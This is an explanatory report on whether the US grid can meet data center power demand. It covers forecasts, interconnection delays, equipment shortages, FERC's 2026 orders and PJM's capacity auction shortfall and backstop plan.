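The 1,066 GW of national requests equals about 83% of existing US utility-scale generating capacity, according to TBR's *The Paradox of AI Infrastructure*. TBR, a market research company, presents Wood Mackenzie's 28% figure (which it credits to Bloomberg) as the most that utilities and grid operators can commit to, and thus as a sign that power is short. In *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members also buy a lot of electricity, instead treats the figure as proof that the demand forecasts were hype.

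The 28% alone can't settle this. A utility may turn down a request because it has no power to offer, or because the request is one of several for the same project, which will be built elsewhere.

Other forecasters don't start from the requests at all, and they measure different things.

| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | Estimates the share of requests that utilities and grid operators will commit to | About 300 GW in the US, eventually |
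| BloombergNEF, projects | Counts the projects it considers likely to go ahead | 118 GW in the US in 2030, 194 GW by 2035 |
| BloombergNEF, chips | Works from expected deliveries of AI chips | 207 GW in the US by 2033 |
| IEA | Projects electricity use, allowing for shortages of chips and grid equipment | 950–1,000 TWh worldwide in 2030, an average of 108–114 GW |

Wood Mackenzie's figure covers power that utilities promise, which data centers may not use for years. If they used 35% of it on average, as US data centers seem to have done in 2025, 300 GW of commitments would mean about 105 GW of actual use. That is close to the IEA's projected average for all data centers worldwide in 2030, so the forecast implies enormous growth even though it excludes 72% of the requests.

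BloombergNEF's 194 GW forecast for US data centers must refer to capacity, as 451 Research's 64.4 GW does. Utility Dive called BloombergNEF's numbers demand, while Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* called the 194 GW capacity and said it would amount to about 20% of US electricity consumption. A constant draw of 194 GW would be 20% of consumption only if the country's total use doubled.

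The two BloombergNEF methods give forecasts for 2030 that differ by 42 GW. Counting projects misses those that nobody has announced yet, and it relies on analysts' judgment about the rest. The forecast based on chips will be too high if buyers can't get enough power to run them all, because some chips will then wait in storage or go to other countries.

BloombergNEF's forecast has also risen quickly. In December 2025 it expected 106 GW by 2035, which was already 36% more than it had expected that April, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). The latest figure is about two and a half times the April one. BloombergNEF said that it had underestimated the capacity already installed in 2025. The 64.4 GW supplied that year also exceeded 451 Research's forecast from June, according to S&P Global. Such large errors about the current year suggest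 that forecasts for 2035 could be far off in either direction.

### What a 100 GW queue could become

The table shows how much power the sites in a 100 GW queue would draw at their peak if every successful project opened in the same year and filled up evenly over five years. The middle completion rate is Wood Mackenzie's 28%. The low and high rates are the shares that qualified for Batch Zero at Oncor (15%) and across ERCOT (41%). Those two shares only measure how much passed a screen, so they probably overstate how much developers will build.

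| Completion rate | First year | Third year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW |
| 28% | 6 GW | 17 GW | 28 GW |
| 41% | 8 GW | 25 GW | 41 GW |
| 100% | 20 GW | 60 GW | 100 GW |

The forecast for the third year ranges from 9 to 25 GW, depending on the completion rate. Timing matters nearly as much. If the projects in the 28% row all open a year late, they draw 11 GW in the third year instead of 17 GW. If the sites never use more than half of their contracted power, every number in the table halves.

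ERCOT's official forecasts have been nearer the bottom of this table than the top. An earlier forecast put peak demand at up to 218 GW by 2031, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck*. A preliminary 2026 forecast put it at up to 368 GW by 2032, according to Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*. The peak in August 2023 was 85.5 GW, so the 2026 forecast implies growth of up to about 282 GW, equal to 60% of everything in the August queue.

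Earlier in 2026, ERCOT considered scaling the requests down by a "realization rate" based on how many large computing loads had opened when expected. It recommended using the loads that qualify for Batch Zero instead. Only a few gigawatts of large computing loads had ever opened, and a rate based on so few sites might not hold for gigawatt campuses. But a project either qualifies or doesn't, so if planners count every qualifying project at full size, they will still be planning for about 205 GW of new load.

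Texas would still have a lot to build under even lower estimates of completion and use. If developers complete 28% of the 474 GW and those projects draw half of their contracted power, they add 66 GW to peak demand, more than three-quarters of the 2023 peak. If developers complete only 15%, the projects add 36 GW.

### The cost of guessing wrong

If a utility prepares for the 25 GW in the third year of the example and only 9 GW of demand arrives, it has 16 GW of unused plants and lines that other customers may have to pay for. If it prepares for 9 GW and 25 GW arrives, it is 16 GW short and has to keep finished data centers waiting or risk running out of power at the peak.

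A phantom request can both delay a real project and lead a utility to build a line that isn't needed. When planners include a 1 GW project in a grid study, they treat that capacity on the lines as taken, so the next applicant may have to wait for a new line. If the first developer then withdraws, the real project has waited unnecessarily, and the utility may already have started on a line that neither project needs.

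Continued growth can make up for a forecast that overestimated total demand, but not always for one that was wrong about where the demand would be. A power plant built too early can serve new demand elsewhere in the region, as long as the lines can carry the power. But a substation built for a campus that never opens may have no other customer nearby.

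## Why does connecting a data center to the grid take years?

A developer can build a data center in about 18 months, but a large site that needs a new high-voltage line may wait four to seven years for power. Studies take one or two of those years. Permits, equipment and construction take most of the rest. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large loads. The operators' proposals could shorten the studies but would do little to speed up the later steps.

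### One 500 MW project

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a campus in northern Virginia, and the site needs a new substation and a new high-voltage line. The times in this table are rough because every site differs.

| Step | Who decides | Rough time | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Dominion | 1–3 months | Missing data, no proof of site control |
| Studies and choice of upgrades | Dominion and PJM | 1–2 years | Other applicants withdraw or change size |
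| Contracts | Dominion and the developer | Alongside the studies | Deposits, minimum payments |
| Permits | State commission, county | 1–2 years | Opposition to the route |
| Equipment and construction | Dominion | 2–4 years | Transformers, breakers, planned outages |
| Energization | Dominion and PJM | 1–3 months | Failed tests |

The steps would take about four to eight and a half years if done one after another. Utilities save some time by overlapping them, for instance by ordering transformers before they have every permit. Dominion warned developers in 2024 that the largest data centers might wait up to seven years.

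The developer applies to Dominion, because PJM has no queue for loads. Once a year, utilities tell PJM which large loads they expect, and PJM decides how much of that load to include in its long-term forecast. PJM (2026) reported that twelve utilities presented their requests on September 29. A project that just misses this review may therefore wait most of a year to enter the forecast PJM uses for regional planning.

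PJM learns of a new load in one of two ways, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Usually the utility already buys transmission service (the right to move power over the high-voltage network) and notifies PJM that it is adding a customer. Otherwise, whoever is buying the service for the data center files a new request, which joins the same queue as proposed power plants. The queue's current study cycle began on September 28 with 617 generation projects totaling nearly 169 GW, and PJM (2026) designed it to take one to two years.

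In the main study, called a load-flow study, engineers add the 500 MW campus to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and calculate the power flow on every line and transformer. They then remove one piece of equipment at a time and rerun the model to see whether anything overloads or the voltage drops too far anywhere. A short-circuit study checks whether the circuit breakers could interrupt the larger currents that a fault might cause. A stability study simulates the first seconds after a fault to see whether generators stay in step and the voltage recovers.

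If a speculative project nearby withdraws, the overload that justified a new line may disappear, and the engineers have to redo the studies.

Dominion then plans the local upgrades, such as the substation, while PJM's board approves the regional ones. These upgrades cost little compared with the campus. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative that objects to paying for such lines, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's area had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that rate, 500 MW would bring about $600 million of new transmission, while the campus would cost around $20 billion on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The developer would willingly pay extra to connect a year sooner, but it can't buy a permit or an earlier place in a planning study.

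Dominion signs contracts with developers in stages. One letter authorizes engineering, a second authorizes construction, and a final agreement covers the supply of electricity. If the developer cancels after the first letter, Dominion loses only design work, and the developer pays for it. If the developer cancels after the second, Dominion may have already started building.

Most new power lines of 138 kilovolts or more in Virginia need approval from the State Corporation Commission, which first hears from landowners along the route. The county may also have to approve the substation, and neither the commission nor the county has to follow PJM's timetable.

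During construction, crews often have to switch off an existing line to connect a new one, which is usually possible only in spring or fall, when demand is low. A transformer that arrives in June may therefore sit unused until October. Finally, Dominion tests the protective equipment and meters and switches the site on, after which the campus may take years to reach 500 MW. A political decision can hold up a site even at this stage, as Governor Abbott's pause did to 17 finished loads in Texas.

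### Why spare generation may not help

A region can have plenty of power plants and still have no room on the lines to a particular site. Grid operators must also leave some of each line's capacity unused in case another line fails.

Suppose three lines feed a substation, each able to carry 500 MW, and local demand peaks at 700 MW. NERC's standards require the grid to keep working after the loss of any one line, so peak demand can't exceed the 1,000 MW that two lines can carry. That leaves 300 MW for new customers, compared with 800 MW if all three lines could be counted on. Adding the 500 MW campus would raise peak demand to 1,200 MW, and if one line failed, each of the other two would carry 600 MW, 20% above its limit.

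Even 300 MW may be optimistic. Power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, and operators have limited control over the split. If one of the two surviving lines took 60% of the flow, it would reach its limit when local demand was 833 MW. That leaves room for 133 MW of new demand, no matter how much spare generation there is at the other end of the lines.

In July 2022, Dominion told developers in eastern Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, that it might be unable to meet all their new demand until 2026. Dominion said it had enough generation, but the transmission lines serving the area were running out of capacity.

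Sometimes the cheapest fix is to replace the wires on existing towers with advanced conductors, which can carry more current. Other devices can shift power from a crowded line to a less loaded one. In its June orders, FERC presses grid operators to consider such options before they settle on a new line. Neither option helps much if a transformer is the limit.

### Transformers, breakers and switchgear

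A 500 MW campus needs large transformers to step down the transmission voltage. Three units of about 300 MW each would let it keep running at full power if one failed. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and relatively few factories can make the largest ones.

Press reports often put the wait for a transformer at 115 to 130 weeks, which is consistent with the averages in Wood Mackenzie's industry surveys. The average wait was about 120 weeks in 2024, up from around 50 in 2021, and power transformers averaged 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Individual waits vary widely, and large transformers took anywhere from 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. In February 2025, the IEA reported waits of up to four years for large power transformers, which matches the top of that range. All these figures predate the 2026 jump in data center spending, so they may understate the current wait.

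Good data on other equipment is harder to find. According to Wood Mackenzie, circuit breakers for the highest voltages, which cut off the current during a fault, took almost three years to arrive at the end of 2023. Switchgear, the cabinets of switches and breakers that distribute power at lower voltages, more often takes about a year, so it is a smaller problem for the grid connection, though a late delivery can still delay the building.

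Suppose a data center takes 18 months (78 weeks) to build, and the utility orders a transformer on the day construction starts. If delivery takes the average 128 weeks, the transformer arrives 50 weeks after the building is finished. If delivery takes 210 weeks, it arrives two and a half years after the building is finished.

The transformer shortage matters most where existing power lines have spare capacity. A project there may need only a substation, so its connection date depends on when the transformer arrives. A project that also needs a new line can usually order its transformer while waiting for the line's permits, so faster deliveries would not save it much time. Some utilities and developers reserve factory slots before they have a specific site, which gets them transformers sooner but delays other buyers.

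### FERC's response

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads (above 20 MW) to the interstate grid. He asked whether flexible loads could be studied within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, according to FERC. He also suggested studying new loads and new power plants together, because a plant close to a data center may make some upgrades unnecessary.

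On April 16, 2026, FERC agreed that reform was urgent and committed to act by June, without proposing any rules. On June 18 it issued six orders instead of the national rule many had expected. The orders went to PJM and to the grid operators for the central Midwest and South (MISO), the Great Plains (SPP), California (CAISO), New York (NYISO) and New England (ISO-NE).

In these "show cause" orders, FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff (its rulebook of rates and terms) appeared unjust or unreasonable, and gave the operator 60 days to defend it or propose changes. For most purposes, the orders define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kilovolts, so they would exclude some sites that Wright's 20 MW threshold would have included.

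FERC set out five categories of reform. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains what the orders suggest under each.

| Category | What it could mean for a large data center |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | Studies in 60–90 days, with firmer proof that the project is ready |
| Costs | Published upgrade costs, and minimum payments even if the site never fills |
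| Data centers beside power plants | Clear terms for sharing a plant's grid connection |
| Flexible loads | Transmission service for sites that agree to limit their use of the grid |
| Power plants serving nearby loads | A joint or faster study of the plant and the data center |

SPP had already done much of this. In January FERC approved SPP's faster study for power plants that serve only a particular large load and stand no more than two substations away from it. If the plant and the data center are that close and about the same size, little of the power has to cross the rest of the grid. But when the plant breaks down, the data center must either draw its 500 MW over the same crowded lines or shut down.

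Other regions made uneven progress. Data center capacity grew faster in MISO than in any other region, rising 43% a year since 2020, but MISO acknowledged that its tariff had no consistent framework for evaluating large loads. In California, utilities run their own load studies, so changing only the grid operator's tariff would not be enough.

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said separate orders would be quicker than a national rule, according to the law firm Linklaters. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

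The operators had 60 days, until August 17, to answer the orders, but they could ask for a pause of up to 90 days while they drafted new rules. PJM and its transmission owners asked for one in late July, and FERC (2026) granted it on August 14, moving the deadline to November 16.

### PJM's plan to halve the study time

Five grid operators have filed reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM's filing changes the studies the most. The others focus on flexible loads, rules for data centers that bring their own power supply, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

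PJM (2026) proposes studying large loads and power plants together, which would cut the projected time from two years to one. An early screening would give each developer a rough idea of the upgrades needed. The developer would then have to put up money and prove the project was ready, both earlier than the current rules require. PJM also wants to show states which upgrades each large load makes necessary.

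The plan could save the 500 MW project up to a year, but the project would still have to get permits, order a transformer and complete construction. PJM acknowledges that neither generation nor transmission is being added fast enough, and that the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence.

The plan may not save even that year. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy large amounts of power, calls it a "mega queue" that would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller has an interest in the outcome because the association's members want connections quickly. But the association had supported PJM's request for more time in August, so it was not against reform in general.

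The objection is plausible. A joint study can find a plant and a data center that solve each other's problems, but it also makes them depend on each other. If a plant withdraws, engineers may have to restudy the data centers that needed its power, and a utility that could once add a customer by notifying PJM might now have to wait for the next joint round. Whether the plan saves time depends mostly on how many projects drop out after the early screening. The stricter financial requirements should reduce that number, but PJM has not yet applied them to loads.

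PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. FERC had not ruled on the plan by early December.

A site can also start before its upgrades are ready if it accepts a non-firm connection. FERC has ordered PJM to offer such an interim service to data centers that share a site with a power plant. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), PJM proposed to start the service in June 2029, partly because it must change its market software, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. A data center that broke ground at the end of 2026 would be finished a year before June 2029.

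### Who has authority over the connection?

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states, and a data center falls on both sides of that division. It is a retail customer of its local utility, but at 500 MW it uses the interstate grid as heavily as a large power plant does.

Wright argued that FERC should regulate the connection itself. FERC has set the terms for connecting power plants since 2003, and a large load can affect the grid's reliability and costs just as much. Upgrade costs also affect transmission rates, which FERC must keep just and reasonable. If each utility sets its own terms, some data centers may get worse treatment than others for no good reason.

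State regulators opposed the idea. The law firm White & Case noted that FERC had historically avoided claiming authority over how loads connect. States have long treated factories and refineries as retail customers. A more practical objection is that a state commission has to answer to households for their bills and for the lines near their homes, which is hard if a federal agency decides which large customers connect and on what terms.

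The June orders are narrower than Wright's proposal. They mainly regulate the transmission service that someone, usually the utility, buys on the data center's behalf. FERC claims authority over the terms of that service, the studies behind it and the cost of the network upgrades, but leaves retail rates and the siting of power plants to the states. Wilson and Li think this makes the orders more likely to survive a legal challenge.

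FERC has since enforced the limit against PJM. On October 9 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have curtailed large loads that did not have matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). So a grid operator can study whether the grid has room for a data center, but it might not be allowed to require the data center to bring its own power plant as a condition of reliable service. The decision makes it harder for PJM to address a power shortage through its connection rules.

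The orders apply only to six regions, which together with their members serve nearly two-thirds of US load. Nothing would change for campuses near Atlanta and Dallas, because the orders do not cover Georgia Power or ERCOT. Linklaters notes that FERC could still write a national rule later. That would revive its dispute with the states.

### Ireland and the Netherlands ran out of room earlier

In Ireland, data centers used more than a fifth of metered electricity in 2024, compared with 4.8% in the United States in 2025. In 2021, the Irish energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in a crowded part of the grid and whether it could supply its own power. In practice, this stopped most new connections around Dublin, and the grid operator, EirGrid, expected the restriction there to last until about 2028.

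The regulator replaced that policy in December 2025. New data centers must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request. PJM tried to impose a similar requirement, but FERC rejected it. Ireland could adopt its rule more easily because one national regulator oversees both the grid and the retail market.

The Netherlands is mainly short of power lines and substations, and the shortage affects far more than data centers. In June 2022 the national grid operator, TenneT, stopped accepting new large connections in two southern provinces, Noord-Brabant and Limburg. By 2025 more than 10,000 businesses and institutions across the country were waiting for a new or larger connection.

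Dutch grid companies used to serve applicants in the order they applied, so a warehouse could get power before a hospital. The regulator now lets them move some applicants ahead, including emergency services, schools, housing and projects that relieve grid congestion. PJM's proposal keeps a "first-ready, first-served" rule. Under it, a data center with money and land can go ahead of a less prepared applicant, regardless of what either will use the power for.

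## Are there enough power plants to meet the demand?

PJM, the grid operator whose region includes the data centers of northern Virginia, has lined up about 4% less supply than its reliability standard requires for the year that starts in June 2028. The shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't mean that PJM expects any. Its size depends heavily on forecasts of data center demand, which utilities have lowered since the summer. Spare capacity is also shrinking in other parts of the country, because demand is growing faster than developers can build plants that can run on cold mornings and hot evenings.

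### How much supply is enough?

Power plants break down and heat waves exceed forecasts, so planners want more capacity than the expected peak. They call the excess the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (installed capacity − forecast peak) ÷ forecast peak

A grid with 1,200 MW of power plants and a forecast peak demand of 1,000 MW has a reserve margin of 20%, which is PJM's target for 2028/29. Planners choose the target by simulating many combinations of weather and breakdowns to find the margin at which supply would fall short about once in ten years.

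Installed capacity is the most a plant can produce, and a plant often can't deliver that much when the grid needs it. A gas plant may fail to start in a deep freeze, and solar panels produce nothing before sunrise on a winter morning. PJM therefore counts only part of each plant's installed capacity, called its accredited capacity, based on how well that kind of plant is likely to perform in the hours when a shortage is most likely. The gas plant that PJM uses as its reference counts for 79% of its installed capacity.

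PJM sets its requirement in accredited megawatts, using a formula in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026):

requirement = forecast peak × (1 + target reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

For 2028/29, the forecast peak is 165,954 MW and the average factor is about 0.783, so the requirement is 165,954 × 1.20 × 0.783, or about 156,000 MW.

By the same formula, a data center that draws 100 MW during the peak hour requires PJM to have another 94 MW of accredited capacity. That would take 119 MW of gas plants, counted at 79% of their rating, or 940 MW of solar panels if they counted for 10%.

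The requirement is lower than the forecast peak because of how PJM counts supply. It credits each kind of plant based on how much one more megawatt of that kind would help. Plants of the same kind tend to fail together, so an extra megawatt helps less than the average existing one, and the credits add up to less than the whole fleet can deliver. The 17 GW gap between accredited supply and the forecast peak therefore doesn't mean that PJM is 17 GW short.

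### How PJM's auction sets a price

PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally about three years ahead. The winners are paid for promising to be available for a year, and power plants earn this on top of what they get for the electricity they sell. Customers can also bid by offering to cut their use when PJM asks, which is called demand response.

Suppose PJM needs 90 MW. One owner offers 60 MW at $50 per megawatt per day, a second offers 40 MW at $120, and a third offers 30 MW at $200. PJM takes all of the first offer and most of the second, and pays both owners $120. If it needed 110 MW, it would also need part of the third offer, and all three owners would get $200. A small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

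In practice, PJM uses a demand curve rather than seeking a fixed amount of capacity. The curve sets a higher price when supply is scarce and a lower one when it is plentiful. A price cap and floor have limited the curve since the auction for 2026/27. In April 2026, FERC extended them to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026).

The prices and margins in this table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

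| Year starting in June | Price, $ per MW-day | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025 | 269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026 | 329.17 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027 | 333.44 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028 | 325.00 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in a single auction, partly because PJM began using its current, stricter method of crediting plants for the year starting in June 2025. Not all of the tightening therefore came from physical changes in supply or demand. The target reserve margin has also risen, but the margins for 2027 and 2028 would be almost four points too low even against the 2026 target of 18.6%.

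### The July 2026 auction

On July 14, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028/29 had secured 138,318 MW of accredited capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, the maximum allowed under the price cap. Utilities that arrange their own supply outside the auction added 10,864 MW, bringing the total to 149,182 MW, which was 6,831 MW below the requirement. The previous auction also fell short, by about 6,500 MW. These were the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the whole region missed its requirement.

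At $325 per megawatt-day, a 100 MW gas plant credited with 79 MW of capacity earns about $9.4 million a year for being available. The capacity bought in the auction totals $16.4 billion, but customers won't pay the auction price for all of it because some have their own plants or contracts.

Despite the high price, new plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. The total capacity offered rose by 3,447 MW, mostly because PJM credited gas plants with more capacity and some plants that had skipped the previous auction took part in this one. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW as plants closed or switched to gas.

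The requirement rose by a similar amount, 3,613 MW. About a third of that came from the higher peak forecast, which PJM attributes largely to data centers and other large loads. The rest came from the same change in plant credits, which raises both the supply and the requirement. Apart from these accounting changes, PJM gained little new supply, while its expected peak grew by 1,375 MW.

### Does the shortfall mean blackouts?

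Even with the 6.8 GW shortfall, PJM expects to have installed capacity 14.7% above its forecast peak. It would run short only if unusually high demand coincided with an unusually large number of breakdowns. That combination is more likely than the standard allows, and PJM describes the result as "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk".

The balance between supply and demand can also change before June 2028. When the previous auction fell short, PJM (2025) listed developments that might help, including a lower demand forecast and owners keeping plants open past their announced closing dates. But the balance could also get worse if a large plant closes early or data centers fill up faster than planners expect.

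If supply ran short, PJM would first pay customers to cut their use, an arrangement called demand response that makes up about 7,000 MW of the capacity it bought. It is also planning rules for curtailing new data centers. It would import what it could from neighboring grids and call on emergency generators. If that wasn't enough, it would order utilities to cut power to neighborhoods in turn, usually for an hour or two each, to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

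PJM has already prepared to use some of these measures. On September 1, 2026, it asked the Department of Energy for emergency powers and got them the same day. According to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the order lets PJM direct customers' backup generators to run as a last resort when the grid is at or near its highest emergency level, at which operators are cutting off customers' power or about to.

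### The backstop purchase

PJM's rules provided for an emergency purchase of capacity, known as a backstop, but only after three auctions in a row had fallen well short. On January 16, 2026, after the first shortfall, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states urged PJM not to wait. That same day, PJM's board told its staff to speed up the purchase.

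In May FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, suggested that PJM might be "too big to function". PJM sped up its work again, which analysts at the investment bank Jefferies saw as a response to the criticism, according to Utility Dive.

The board considered letting buyers sign up for the new supply voluntarily but rejected the idea because they might not sign up for enough, as PJM (2026) explained in a late July letter. Each utility would have a reason to stay out, since it would still benefit from the more reliable grid that others had paid for.

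PJM filed its plan with FERC on July 31. It would buy up to 6,831 MW for terms of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. At that price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM would buy less if data centers signed their own contracts for new plants or agreed to cut their demand. It hoped to take offers from September 30 to October 21.

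Most of the argument was about who should pay. In spring, Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state offices that represent household customers, objected that an early version could charge areas with no data centers. They also feared that existing customers would have to pay for unneeded plants if the AI boom faded. In a member poll that PJM (2026) reported in May, the developer EDF Renewables warned that the companies that own local wires might have no way to pass the cost on to the data centers.

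PJM can't solve this by itself, because states set retail rates. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM acknowledged its plan would work only if states protected other customers.

On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months to settle disputed points, mainly how to divide the costs. PJM postponed the purchase. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports Swett's criticism of the situation.

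PJM filed a new version on October 29, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM would now divide the cost based on how much each area's large loads are expected to grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. Areas without such growth would pay little or nothing, which addresses part of the consumer advocates' objection. In areas with data centers, how much households pay would still depend on their state. The new version also removes an exemption for some municipal utilities and cooperatives and requires companies that leave PJM to keep paying their share. Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, with results on May 10.

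There may be little left to buy by then. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports a Jefferies estimate that the purchase could shrink to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. If lower forecasts explain the whole reduction, they cut the expected peak by about 6.6 GW, or only 4%, so a modest error in the forecast can create or remove the entire shortfall.

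The shortage could still be real despite the lower forecasts. Some projects may have slipped past 2028/29, in which case PJM will need the plants a year or two later. Utilities also have a new reason to report less growth, because an area that does so pays a smaller share of the bill. But the new forecasts may well be more accurate, since utilities previously had an incentive to report too much growth and doing so cost them little.

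Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, wants capacity auctions to rely less on long-range forecasts. In November it asked FERC to order PJM to hold a "prompt" auction, according to *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026). A prompt auction takes place shortly before the delivery year, when planners know which data centers have opened. But a high price would then come too late for anyone to build a plant in response. PJM's next regular auction, for 2029/30, is scheduled for December 2026.

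### Why high prices have not produced plants

The July auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year began. A large gas plant takes around three years to build once the developer has permits and equipment, so even an owner who decided to build on the day of the auction would have missed the deadline. PJM is trying to return to holding auctions three years ahead, but that would still leave a developer little time to spare.

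Gas turbines are the worst equipment bottleneck. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones. GE Vernova ended 2025 with 83 GW of orders and reserved factory slots, about four years of work at the roughly 20 GW a year it planned to reach. The manufacturers are expanding cautiously because a similar boom around 2000 collapsed and left them with idle factories. Some data center developers are buying smaller turbines and engines for their own sites, but building those takes some of the same parts and skilled workers.

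Scarcity has also raised costs. PJM estimates how much a new plant would need to earn from the capacity market on top of its profits from selling electricity. Between the last two auctions, that estimate rose by 35% to 93% in all but one of the areas PJM modeled.

An auction also guarantees the price for only one year, while a developer may need 20 years to repay the loans for a gas plant. In January PJM's board said that one-year prices might not provide the "stable revenue streams" investors need. The backstop is meant to fix that problem by giving the winning plants 15-year terms.

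Connecting a power plant to the grid is also slow, for many of the same reasons as connecting a data center. Costs can change late in the process. RWE Clean Energy went through several rounds of studies for a 125 MW solar and battery project in Maryland before it learned of large additional upgrade costs. FERC rejected the company's complaint, according to Utility Dive, but Swett said the case raised wider concerns about building enough generation.

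Many projects have cleared the queue but still aren't under construction, so there must be other obstacles. In October 2025, PJM counted about 44 GW of projects at the construction stage. Roughly three-quarters were still in engineering and procurement or suspended, according to Utility Dive, and 11.3 GW were being built or partly running. Developers had completed 2.1 GW in PJM so far that year, compared with 4.8 GW in 2024. Gas plants have to wait for equipment and may also need air pollution permits and new pipelines. Solar and wind farms often face local opposition.

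The price cap probably had little effect on how much capacity PJM secured in July. When PJM reran the auction with the same offers but no cap or floor, the price rose to $555 in most of the region and $777 around Chicago. The total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have secured only 77 MW more. Nearly all of the extra money would have gone to plants that had already agreed to be available for less.

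The cap could matter more over a longer period. The simulation doesn't include plants that developers never proposed because they expected the cap, and PJM says a cap can reduce investment. Governors and FERC accepted that risk to limit household bills. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Howland (2026) reported that Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research warned of an "intervention doom loop". If each shortage leads officials to intervene again, investors trust the market less and build less, which leads to the next shortage.

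A plant started in response to the first price jump, in July 2024, could hardly be running by now, so it is too early to conclude that high prices have failed to bring new plants. But the small amount of construction suggests that many investors don't expect the prices to last.

### Keeping old plants open

Keeping an old plant running is much faster than building a new one. PJM has lost about 15 GW of generation to retirements since 2022 (Kasznica, Cooper and Landau, 2026), which is more than twice the July shortfall.

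Some owners have postponed closing their plants because capacity prices rose. PJM can also pay an owner to keep a plant open when closing it would overload the local grid. It has agreed to do this for the Brandon Shores coal plant near Baltimore, which will run until new transmission lines are ready. Electricity customers in the area pay the plant's costs.

Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has ordered some power plants to stay open after their owners planned to close them. It uses section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote for wars and other emergencies. The first order, issued just over a week before the planned closure, kept open the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which can produce about 1,400 MW. The next kept open two oil and gas units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, with a combined capacity of 760 MW. Each order lasts at most 90 days, but the department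 has repeatedly renewed these two and issued similar ones for coal plants in other states.

The orders add capacity, and the department argues that demand from data centers has made closures too risky. Critics, including the state of Michigan, say that the grid operators had already planned for the closures and that there is no emergency. The plants are also expensive to run. Consumers Energy, Campbell's owner, reported a net cost of $80 million in about the first four months, which customers across much of the Midwest have to cover. Old plants also break down more often, and an owner with only a 90-day order has little reason to pay for major repairs.

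A less expensive option is to reuse a closed plant's grid connection. In January 2026, FERC approved a separate, faster PJM process for new plants that take over a retiring plant's connection rights, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Accepts PJM’s Replacement Generation Interconnection Process*. This saves time in the queue, but the developer still has to find a turbine.

### The rest of the country

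The 2025 long-term assessment from NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years and winter peak demand by 246 GW. NERC attributed much of the growth to data centers. Thirteen of the 23 areas in the assessment, which include parts of Canada, faced some risk of running short of power during the decade. The assessment was released in January 2026.

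NERC puts an area at high risk if it could run short of power even in normal conditions, and at elevated risk if it could do so only in extreme weather. The high-risk areas included PJM, Texas, the Pacific Northwest, and the territory of MISO, the grid operator for the central Midwest and South. Texas has a lot of solar power and is most likely to run short after sunset and on winter mornings. The Northwest relies on dams, so a dry year can leave it short during a cold spell.

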